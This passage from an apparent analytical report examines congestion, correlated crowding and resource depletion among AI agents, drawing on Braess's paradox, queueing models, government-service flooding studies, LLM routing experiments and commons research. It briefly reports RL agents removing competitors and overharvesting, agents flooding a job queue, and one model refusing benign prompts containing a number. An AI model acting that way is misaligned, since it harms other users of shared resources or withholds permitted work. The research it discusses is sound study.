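At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The government then builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link to B and on to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow.

Every driver saves time by using the link, whatever the others do. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so reaching B through A is always quicker than taking the 45-minute road. Likewise, getting from A to End is always quicker through B. All 4,000 drivers therefore take the new route, and every journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, confirms that this is an equilibrium, because a lone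 driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

That lone driver would lose five minutes but would also leave one of the crowded roads, saving the other 3,999 drivers about 40 minutes in total. The trap has the same structure as when two agents both flood an API. The link does no damage if only a few people use it. With the link open, the best possible average is about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than without it. To reach that average, 500 drivers would take the link and arrive in 45 minutes while the other 3,500 took 67.5, but each of the slower drivers would then gain by switching to the link.

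Roughgarden and Tardos's bound also limits this paradox. When delays are linear and each user makes up a negligible share of the traffic, a new link can increase total travel time by a factor of at most 4/3. In this example, the factor is about 1.23. Roughgarden and Tardos mention evidence of similar effects after congested cities built new roads. Nagurney and Nagurney stress that the paradox arises only when users choose their routes independently, so a planner who assigned the routes could ignore a harmful link.

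For AI agents, the new link could be a tool. Suppose every agent gains access to a fast search service that relies on two shared databases, and most agents previously used only one of them. Each agent might reasonably prefer the new tool, even though all of them end up with slower answers. Whether this happens depends on the delays and on which alternatives the agents have. A test with one agent would not reveal the problem, because the tool would be faster for a single agent.

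### Queues near full capacity

Linear delays are a poor description of a busy server. The airline's API in the earlier example rejected calls above its limit, but many services let requests wait in line instead. In the simplest standard model, requests arrive at random, and a single server handles them one at a time and needs a random amount of time for each. Roughgarden gives the mean delay in this model as

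mean delay = 1 / (capacity − load)

Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a minute. At a load of 90, the mean delay is 1/10 of a minute, or six seconds. The table also lists the marginal external cost, which for this formula is load / (capacity − load)².

| Requests per minute | Mean delay | Delay that an extra request adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 90 | 6 seconds | 54 seconds |
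| 95 | 12 seconds | 3.8 minutes |
| 99 | 60 seconds | 99 minutes |

The delay doubles when the load rises from 90 to 95 requests a minute, then grows fivefold when the load reaches 99. The delay that an extra request causes others rises even faster. At a load of 50, it is about as long as the request's own wait, but at 99 it is 99 times as long. These figures apply to a small increase in traffic. At 100 requests a minute, the queue would grow without limit. An agent that watches only its own delay would see six seconds at a load of 90, and would have little reason to suspect that each of its requests delays other users by a combined total of nearly a minute.

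For the same load, many small agents have less reason to hold back than a few large ones, because more of the delay each one causes falls on others. If one agent sends 60 of the 90 requests, about 36 of the 54 seconds of delay fall on its own requests, so it has some reason to slow down. If 90 agents with different principals each send one request a minute, almost all the delay falls on others.

The price of anarchy for such queues also has no fixed limit, and depends on how close the traffic can come to the capacity of the smallest server. If every server in a network can handle at least 100 requests a minute, Roughgarden's formula gives a worst ratio of about 1.2 when the total traffic is at most 50 requests a minute, 2.1 when it is at most 90, and 5.5 when it is at most 99. Spare capacity therefore limits the harm selfish routing can do, as well as shortening the queue.

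Delays in real services can be shorter or longer than in this model. If every request took the same time to process, the mean delay at a load of 90 would be 3.3 seconds instead of six. If the standard deviation of processing times were three times the mean, the delay would average almost 28 seconds. Agents' requests may well be the more variable kind, since an agent can ask for a single fact or for the analysis of a long document.

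*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to platforms that run language models for many customers at once. Two requests with the same number of tokens can cause very different delays, depending on when they arrive, whether they come in bursts and what the platform already has in its cache. A flat price per token does not reflect these differences, so an agent trying to keep its bill low may still send requests when the platform is busiest.

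### Agentic flooding of government services

The best collection of field evidence comes from public administration. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, August 2026) examines 84 possible cases in which AI overloaded a government service. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service.

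Here AI changes the amount of traffic, which is fixed in the price-of-anarchy bounds. People tend to apply for something when they expect the benefit to outweigh the time and trouble of applying. If an agent does the paperwork, more applications become worthwhile. This effect predates language models. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. Many of the new requests may be legitimate, and Schmitz and colleagues consider easier access to government good in itself. But each applicant delays everyone else in the queue without bearing that delay, which is largest when a service runs close to capacity, as many public services already do.

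The researchers searched 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected and gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer checked the results. A case had to meet three criteria:

- There was a plausible and specific way in which AI could make requests to the service cheaper.
- There was evidence that demand had changed in a matching way. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
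- A government source or a reputable outside source, such as an established news outlet, had attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in twenty candidate cases qualified. Most of the rest were excluded because no one had publicly blamed AI. The 84 remaining cases come from 11 countries. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%), and only third parties did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services are the largest group, with 19 cases.

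Some German social courts saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and largely attributed this to claims written with AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A court already using more than about 65% of its capacity could not keep up with a 55% increase. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

Schmitz and colleagues found that requests were more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with both true in half of them. Greater complexity can be as harmful as greater volume. In the queue with a capacity of 100 requests and a load of 90, a 5% increase in the processing time of each request would reduce the capacity to about 95 and raise the mean delay from six seconds to more than 11.

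Schmitz and colleagues conclude that flooding is likely widespread, but that their data do not support causal or quantitative claims about AI's role. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The collection probably misses many real cases that nobody attributed to AI, and it may include some false ones.

The researchers support their conclusion by arguing that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This argument seems weaker than it sounds. The researchers selected cases in which someone had blamed AI, so the sources agree partly because of how the cases were found. The mistakes also need not be independent, since officials everywhere read similar news about AI, and an office with a backlog may find AI a convenient explanation.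 The evidence is stronger where officials could see the change in the documents themselves, as with the enormous court filings, than where they inferred it from a rising count.

The study also provides less evidence about autonomous agents than its title suggests. It counts ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents, and in 87% of the cases the main mechanism was that AI made text easy to produce. People typically had a model write the text and did the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear evidence yet of more advanced use, such as agents that navigate government websites on their own. They note that such use would be harder to detect, because a form filled in by an agent can look exactly like one filled in by a person.

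Most users seem to have acted in good faith, and the overload was a side effect of their requests. A few cases involved organized campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations, and the overload was an attack where the aim was to overwhelm an office. The damage so far has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked officials and requests for larger budgets, but less strain than earlier mass-comment campaigns had caused. They do not estimate how much longer other applicants had to wait, which one would need to know to calculate the external cost.

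## Crowding when similar agents choose alike

The bounds on congestion assume that users have reached an equilibrium, but AI agents built on the same model may never reach one. If they all read the same message and reason about it the same way, they tend to pick the same road or server at the same time and leave the others nearly empty. This can cause large losses even where purely selfish behavior would cause none.

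### Why correlated choices do not average out

Suppose 50 commuters choose between the two identical roads from the earlier example. If each commuter tosses a fair coin, the number on the first road will usually be close to 25. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 12.5, so the number typically differs from 25 by about 3.5.

Now suppose that the commuters travel in five blocks of ten, and each block tosses one coin for all its members. The average number on the first road is still 25, but the variance is 125. If blocks of n₁, n₂ and so on each toss a fair coin, the variance is

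¼ · (n₁² + n₂² + …)

Because of the squares, one block of ten adds as much variance as 100 commuters who decide separately.

Real agents are rarely in perfect lockstep. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for weaker dependence. If N agents each choose an option with probability p, and the choices of any two have correlation ρ, the number who choose it has variance

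N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

A correlation of 0 means the agents' choices are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. With 50 agents, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost six times as large as it would be with a correlation of 0.

Each day's average travel time on the two roads is 60 minutes plus 160 times the squared difference between one road's share of commuters and one half. The expected travel time therefore rises linearly with the variance of that share.

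| How the 50 commuters choose | Typical distance from an equal split | Expected travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 3.5 commuters | 60.8 minutes |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 8.6 commuters | 64.7 minutes |
| Five blocks of ten | 11.2 commuters | 68 minutes |
| All choose alike | 25 commuters | 100 minutes |

A larger population fixes the problem only in the first row, where commuters choose independently. In that case, the expected excess over 60 minutes is 40/N for N commuters, which is 0.8 minutes for 50 commuters and about two seconds for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.1, the excess stays above four minutes for any number of commuters.

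### One warning on two roads

Ezaki and colleagues ran this game with 50 agents, each a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, over 60 simulated mornings. Each agent received the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on each of the last five days, and that morning's traffic broadcast. The agents could not talk to each other. The team instructed all of them to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. It tried four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of each.

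| Morning broadcast | Mean travel time | Agents changing roads each morning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 66% |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | 71% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 minutes | 7% |

Without a broadcast, nearly every agent switched after each slow trip it had. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next morning, and the agents then kept moving back and forth. The bare tip came closest to balance.

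The warning produced a different failure, in which about 96% of the agents used the same road day after day. They seem to have avoided the emptier road because they expected other agents to rush to it, so the rush never happened. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although such explanations do not prove what caused the choices. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten of these runs to day 100, and the pattern persisted in every one.

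At a typical split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched roads alone would take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The equal split is the only equilibrium on these roads and also the best possible outcome, so selfish agents who predicted each other correctly would lose nothing. The whole loss of 35 minutes comes from failing to reach that equilibrium. In Braess's paradox, by contrast, each driver's best choice makes everyone slower.

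The agents learned little from experience. In smaller groups of 20, the few that tried the emptier road went back to the crowded one the next morning, even though their trip had been fast. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average travel time from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the bare tip raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

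The variance formula covers the frozen runs only if "correlation" includes a shared leaning. Each agent made its own random draw, but the odds favored one road so heavily that the randomness hardly mattered. An observer who did not know which road the agents would favor would see a correlation of about 0.85 between any two agents' choices, and the formula then gives about 94 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues split the excess travel time into a part due to a steady leaning and a part due to day-to-day variation. The leaning accounted for almost all of the excess when the broadcast was the warning, and about half when it was yesterday's travel times.

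### Other models, other wordings

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents also became more reluctant to take the emptier road when they read the warning, but it added only about three minutes to the Claude agents' travel times and five to the Gemini agents'. Their travel times were already long with the bare tip, averaging about 86 minutes for Claude and 79 for Gemini, compared with 64 for GPT-5.4 mini. Neither population stuck to one road as firmly as the GPT agents did, but both wasted a lot of time with either message.

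More reasoning helped one model but not another. When Ezaki and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering, its average under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, jammed one road in all ten runs. It averaged about 92 minutes with the bare tip, so it apparently predicted a rush without the warning.

Small changes in wording also matter. One paraphrase of the warning left GPT-5.4 mini's travel time at 95 minutes, while another reduced it to 83. The format of the data can determine whether agents synchronize, and the same format may have opposite effects on different companies' agents. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading the others' relative positions. GPT agents lined up with each other when they read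 numerical summaries but never when they read histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the agents' influence on each other was strong.

On the roads, warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. When 12 of the 50 GPT agents got the tip and the warning, and the other 38 got yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 63.5 minutes, barely better than when every agent got the tip alone. About 70% of the agents that read the travel times chose the road that was emptier yesterday, compared with only 4% of the warned agents. That is too many of the first group and too few of the second, so the errors partly cancel out. If both groups keep choosing at these rates, warning 30% of the agents would put close to half of all agents on that road. But whoever sends the broadcasts would have to know how each group reacts, and the right share to warn would probably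 change with the next model.

### When people share the road with agents

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play the game in twelve groups of 20. The groups averaged 62 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning, about what a group of 20 would average by tossing coins. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

Some people followed the tip almost every day and others consistently avoided it, so their choices were not random. These habits were fairly stable over the 40 rounds and balanced out, with 51% of the people taking the recommended road on average. The comparison with the agents is not entirely fair, because the people earned money for short trips and their instructions did not ask them to think about other drivers' reactions.

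Another 240 people played in mixed groups, where everyone read the tip and the warning. They knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Group | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Everyone's mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

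As the agents kept avoiding the recommended road, the people learned to take it. In the last row, the people could hardly have done more to help. If 15 agents crowd onto one road, that road takes at least 80 minutes, and the five people do best by taking the other road and arriving in 40 minutes.

The agents' crowding was a beneficial externality for the people in these groups, but the agents harmed each other. If they had been driving for clients, those clients would have arrived 36 minutes later than neighbors who chose for themselves. This harm is hard to see in the group average. With ten agents, the average was only two minutes above the ideal, even though the agents were already almost ten minutes slower than the people.

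The people also adapted even though they misjudged how many players were agents. When agents made up 25% of the players, people guessed 63% on average. They could have adapted just by returning to whichever road had been fast. The finding that imbalance grows with the number of agents is based on eight sets of groups, some of which the researchers recruited at the same time, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the differences suggests.

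### Capacity that stays unused

Crowding can also waste capacity that every agent knows about. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could complete two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then complete six a round, but a shared status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed Server A as unavailable.

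The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one test, 12 agents had so far used only B. With the basic instructions, no agent built on GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 ever tried A. Adding a 69-word note saying that A might recover, along with a more detailed status report, raised the share that tried it to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku. Haiku's groups then completed an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round, and Luna's completed 7.5. Luna's groups did better because their agents disagreed about whether to try A.

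In the final test, the agents had one round left to complete nine jobs, and each saw a record of a successful request at A. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but favored the smaller one and completed 4.9. If all nine agents had independently chosen A with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 on average.

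Here too, the agents missed an obvious gain. An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, but it would have been certain to finish at B. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing did not solve the problem.

A further test separates correlation from the agents' overall preferences. The researchers put a random number into each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one condition, and each saw a different number in the other. Across all groups, each prompt appeared equally often in both conditions.

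| Model | Jobs completed, same number | Jobs completed, different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.1 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.5 | 7.25 |

Server A received almost the same share of requests in both conditions (160 and 158 of 216 for Sol), so almost all of the gain came from breaking up the blocks. The trick did not work for Haiku, which always chose A whatever the number was, or for Luna, whose agents barely reacted. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

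Crowding onto A also did no harm when Haiku sent every request there with lower demand (six jobs left instead of nine) or more time (one more round to play). A tester who counts how often agents agree would raise a false alarm in those cases.

### Branch names, job queues and robotaxis

Agents can crowd even when they have almost unlimited options. Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them tried to create a branch (a separate working copy of the code) called "mvp-game-loop", although a shared repository can hold only one branch of that name. In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents had a way to communicate, so they could have compared plans beforehand.

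Anthropic also attributes the flooding of its job queue to conformity. In one run, the queue accepted only about one request in 20,000. Similarity plausibly made this worse, since every agent thought to ask more often and none held back. But when a queue has limited bandwidth, even agents with nothing in common can gain by polling aggressively. Anthropic did not run the queue with a mixture of models, so how much of the loss similarity caused is unknown. Its researchers expect real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models.

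During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many similar driverless cars requested remote help at once. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request remote confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage caused what the company calls a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

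Such a system can look safe for years. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten need it at any moment, and 20 operators will nearly always be enough. If a power cut makes a tenth of the cars ask for help at once, those 20 operators face 100 requests. Waymo says that it introduced its confirmation rule during its early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. It has not said how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited, and it names the outage and the dead traffic lights as the main causes of the gridlock.

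Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can proceed more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for remote assistance, but the cars will still all follow the same new rule.

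### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the logic behind these failures in 1994 with his El Farol bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. Any method of predicting the crowd will be wrong if everyone uses it, because everyone will go when it predicts an empty bar and stay home when it predicts a full one.

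Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language-model agents play this game. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had gone with a probability of one half, so that expected demand matched capacity, the bar would have been overcrowded in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models overcrowd the bar more often because they reason more alike.

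The evidence for that explanation is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness they added. The comparison with 31% is also harsh on the agents, because they earned a point for going when the bar had room or staying away when it did not, and otherwise lost a point. Under those rewards, agents that randomize in equilibrium would each go about 65% of the time and overcrowd the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did roughly what these rewards encouraged, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

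In another test, three agents with an "optimist" personality shared a bar with room for one and overcrowded it in 89% of rounds, although the measured correlation between their choices was close to zero. The bar was overcrowded because each agent went too often, a shared tendency like the one on the frozen road, and not because their choices varied together from round to round.

### Whether diversity helps

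Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that mixing different agents can reduce or worsen crowding, depending on the ratio of capacity to population. Seven agents, running on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, competed for a resource that could serve one to six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than a simple baseline did. Above that point, they overloaded it less often, and almost never when capacity was plentiful. The same reversal appeared with 11 and 15 agents.

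In the most sophisticated version, agents could sense each other and join groups. The seven agents usually split into two opposing blocks of three, with one agent left over. The squares of those sizes add up to 19, compared with 49 for a single block of seven. Johnson argues that this split limits the swings in demand, which reduces overload when the resource is scarce.

The design supports a much narrower conclusion than "diversity hurts when resources are scarce". The baseline, which Johnson labels as identical models, uses no language model. It is a set of independent coin tosses with probability equal to capacity divided by population, so it uses the capacity, which the other agents never find out. When Johnson gave identical models the ability to learn, they did worse under scarcity than every other group, including the diverse ones.

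A crossover near one half would appear even without any intelligence, for example if seven agents each requested the resource with probability one half without considering anything about it.

| Capacity | Overload with fair coins | Overload with coins matched to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 77% | 32% |
| 5 of 7 | 6% | 36% |

With a capacity of one, agents flipping fair coins would overload the resource 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% that Johnson reports for the agents that formed groups. The crossover may therefore reflect little more than demand staying near half of the population at every capacity. Johnson's advice to run identical, cheap firmware in a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations follows only if that firmware randomizes at the right rate.

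In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested diversity more directly by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a month. Some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, some for differing from one, and some for any valid answer. The table shows the share of pairs whose answers matched.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
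|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two language models, all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Pairing different models removed most of the unwanted agreement, but it also made the models worse at matching when matching was the goal. Agents that must agree on a file format, for example, would probably benefit from being alike.

The models could give different answers but often didn't. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list 100 answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but copies still gave the same answer more often than people did. Giving the models human personas helped copies of the same model differ, but not pairs of different models. The data are from November 2025, and the models varied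 widely even then. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

Naming a city is an easy test of diversity because almost any difference between agents is enough, but with two roads the differences also have to be in the right proportions. Under the warning, 4% of the GPT agents took the emptier road, as did 13% of the Claude agents and 13% of the Gemini agents. In an equal mix of the three, if each kept its habits, only 10% would take the emptier road, and the average trip would last about 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and the agents might adapt to each other. But buying agents from three companies would not be enough if all three favor the same road, whereas copies of a single model came close to balance when a quarter of them received a different message.

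Deliberate randomness makes agents' choices differ more dependably, provided that the agents use it and know roughly what odds to aim for. Some waste remains, however. With nine jobs and two servers, agents choosing independently with the best odds complete 7.4 jobs on average. Completing all eight every time would require someone to decide which agents go to B. The agents can't decide this by each reasoning harder, because any argument for sending one of them to B applies equally to the other eight.

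## Depletion of a common resource

Depletion of a shared resource lasts longer than overload, and it also affects agents that arrive after the heavy users have gone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case of overload in which small code-hosting sites went down when crawlers competed to download training data from them. Such a site can recover once enough of the crawlers stop.

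### Stocks and flows

A common-pool resource is subtractable, meaning each unit one user takes is lost to the others, and it is hard to keep users out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives fisheries, groundwater, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit as examples. It also distinguishes the stock of a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, from its flow, such as the fish that grow up each year. Users can live off the flow indefinitely, but its size depends on the state of the stock.

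The resources that software agents share differ in what carries over from one period to the next.

| Resource | Units that nobody uses | Supply after heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| API with a limit per minute | Expire after a minute | Full again the next minute |
| Bandwidth | Expire immediately | Full again as soon as traffic falls |
| Daily pool of API credits | Last until the reset | Low or empty until the reset, then full |
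| Token budget for one night | Last until morning | Low or empty for the remaining jobs |
| Battery reserve | Stay in the battery | Low until something recharges it |

All five resources are subtractable, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for the others. Bandwidth and the API's limit per minute are flows, so agents can congest them but not deplete them. Credits and tokens are stocks that agents can exhaust, as in the token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a team that uses up its daily credits well before the reset, which also stalls the agents that used them sparingly. But these stocks don't grow, and the reset refills the pool regardless of how much the agents used. Only the battery resembles a fishery, and only if it recharges more slowly when it is low.

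Most of these resources only partly meet the second condition. Agents usually can't exclude each other, but the owner can revoke a key or divide a credit pool into individual quotas. Unlike the fish in an ocean, which are hard to divide, a credit pool is a commons only because someone left it undivided.

### Five agents and a stock of 100

Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 units. At the end of each period, whatever they have left doubles, up to a maximum of 100:

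next stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total harvest)

If each agent takes 10 units, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can continue forever. Taking less would not increase later harvests, because the stock can't exceed 100.

Now suppose that one agent takes 20 units in a single period while the others take 10 each. Only 40 units remain, and the stock recovers to 80. The agents can now take at most 40 units per period, or 8 each, without shrinking the stock further. If they keep taking 10 each, the stock falls to 60 and then to 20, and they use up the rest in the next period.

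The agents can restore the stock to 100 units by taking only 6 units each for one period, which leaves 50 of the 80 units to grow back. Each agent gives up 4 units, so the group loses 20 units because one agent took 10 extra. That agent still gains 6 units overall, while the other four lose 16 in total. A single user of the whole stock would bear the entire loss of 20, so it would take the extra 10 only if it valued a unit now more than two units in the next period.

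The agent keeps its gain only if the others help restore the stock. If the stock stays at 80, every agent loses 2 units in each later period, and after five periods the agent has lost everything it gained. If all five agents take 20 units in the hope of the same gain, they exhaust the stock immediately.

In the period when one agent takes too much, the other four still get their 10 units, so a tester who compared the agents' results in that period would find no side effect. With congestion, by contrast, each additional user delays the others immediately.

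### Open access, ruin and rules

Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation of fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, which is the value of the catch minus the costs of fishing. As Copes (1972) explains in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation*, any rent attracts more labor and capital if anyone is free to enter the fishery.

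A made-up lake shows how the rent disappears. More fishing leaves fewer fish, so when n boats fish regularly, each catches 30 − n crates a day. A day's fishing costs each boat the value of 10 crates.

| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Rent is highest with ten boats, but an eleventh would still make a profit, so boats keep joining until there are 20 and the rent is gone. The fish survive, but it takes twice as many boats to bring in the same catch. If automation cut the cost of a day's fishing to one crate, 29 boats would fish and catch only 29 crates in total. AI agents can make some resources cheaper to harvest, and this can leave less for everyone.

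*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture receives all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. This holds only while each herdsman's share of the damage is smaller than his gain. If five herdsmen share the damage equally, even a selfish one will stop when the total damage from another animal is more than five times what it brings in. For resources that are hard to fence off, Hardin favored "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes.

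William Forster Lloyd had made Hardin's argument in lectures in the 1830s, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop replied to Hardin that common property had supported useful institutions since prehistory, and that economists had confused it with unrestricted access. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's account conceptually flawed because Hardin blames free will in a limited world and relies on coercive policies, unlike the earlier literature on property rights. Hardin later made a narrower claim in an encyclopedia entry hosted by Econlib, predicting ruin for an "unmanaged commons".

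The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the evidence that users can manage a commons themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the shared pasture as they could feed through the winter. *Rules, Games, and Common-Pool Resources* (Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, 1994) reports laboratory experiments in which participants who could not communicate overused the resource. Groups that could talk did much better, even though nobody enforced their promises. Many of Ostrom's field cases are institutions that had already lasted a long time, so they show that self-government can work but not how often it does.

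Ostrom identified eight design principles that long-lived institutions tended to share. Most have a plausible counterpart for software agents.

| Principle | Possible counterpart for software agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use what | Verified accounts, each linked to a principal |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A quota that shrinks when the stock does |
| Users help to change the rules | Principals or their agents vote on quotas |
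| Monitors who answer to the users | Usage logs that every user can inspect |
| Penalties that start small | Slower service first, suspension later |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A quick appeal to the operator |
| Authorities respect users' right to organise | The provider lets customers divide their allowance |
| Several layers for large systems | Limits for each agent, organisation and platform |

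Account checks, adjustable quotas, logs and layered limits are mostly engineering tasks. Shared rule-making, dispute settlement and the threat of a penalty depend on users expecting to meet again. A ban the next day doesn't affect an agent that runs for only an hour, and the agent might return under a new identity. Its principal usually remains, so penalties are more likely to work if they reach the principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that voluntary restraint is unlikely to work, because organisations whose agents hold back will get less than those whose agents don't.

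### Agents that learned to overharvest

The one-shot game in which two agents flood an API is too simple for a commons, where restraint is a matter of behavior over many periods. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended such games to cover this. Their definition compares four long-run payoffs: R if both agents follow a cooperative policy, P if both follow a selfish one, and S and T for the cooperative and the selfish agent if only one of them cooperates. The situation is a social dilemma if

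- R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation is worth having, and
- T > R, which tempts agents through greed, or P > S, which tempts them through fear.

In the Gathering game, two agents collected apples and could use a beam to temporarily remove each other from play. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam more when apples were scarce. But the apples reappeared on a fixed timer however many the agents took, so the agents were competing for a renewing supply that they could not permanently deplete. They also removed competitors deliberately to get more apples, so the removal was not a side effect.

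Perolat and colleagues added a stock of apples that agents could destroy. Apples regrew faster when more uncollected apples were nearby, and an area stripped bare stayed empty until the next episode. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Groups did well at first because they moved at random and left many apples behind. After about 900 training episodes, the agents had become so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At their worst, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

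The groups later recovered because agents learned to remove each other with a beam, not because they learned restraint. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, and total harvests slightly exceeded their original level. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. On maps where agents could keep each other out, inequality rose. An evaluator who measured only sustainability would consider such a takeover a success.

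### Language models at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on the same stock of 100 units in a simulation called GovSim. In each run, five copies of one model shared a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. Each month the agents chose their harvests privately, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The resource collapsed if it fell below 5 units. The table shows results for six of the models, each averaged over 15 runs.

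| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Total harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 62.4 |
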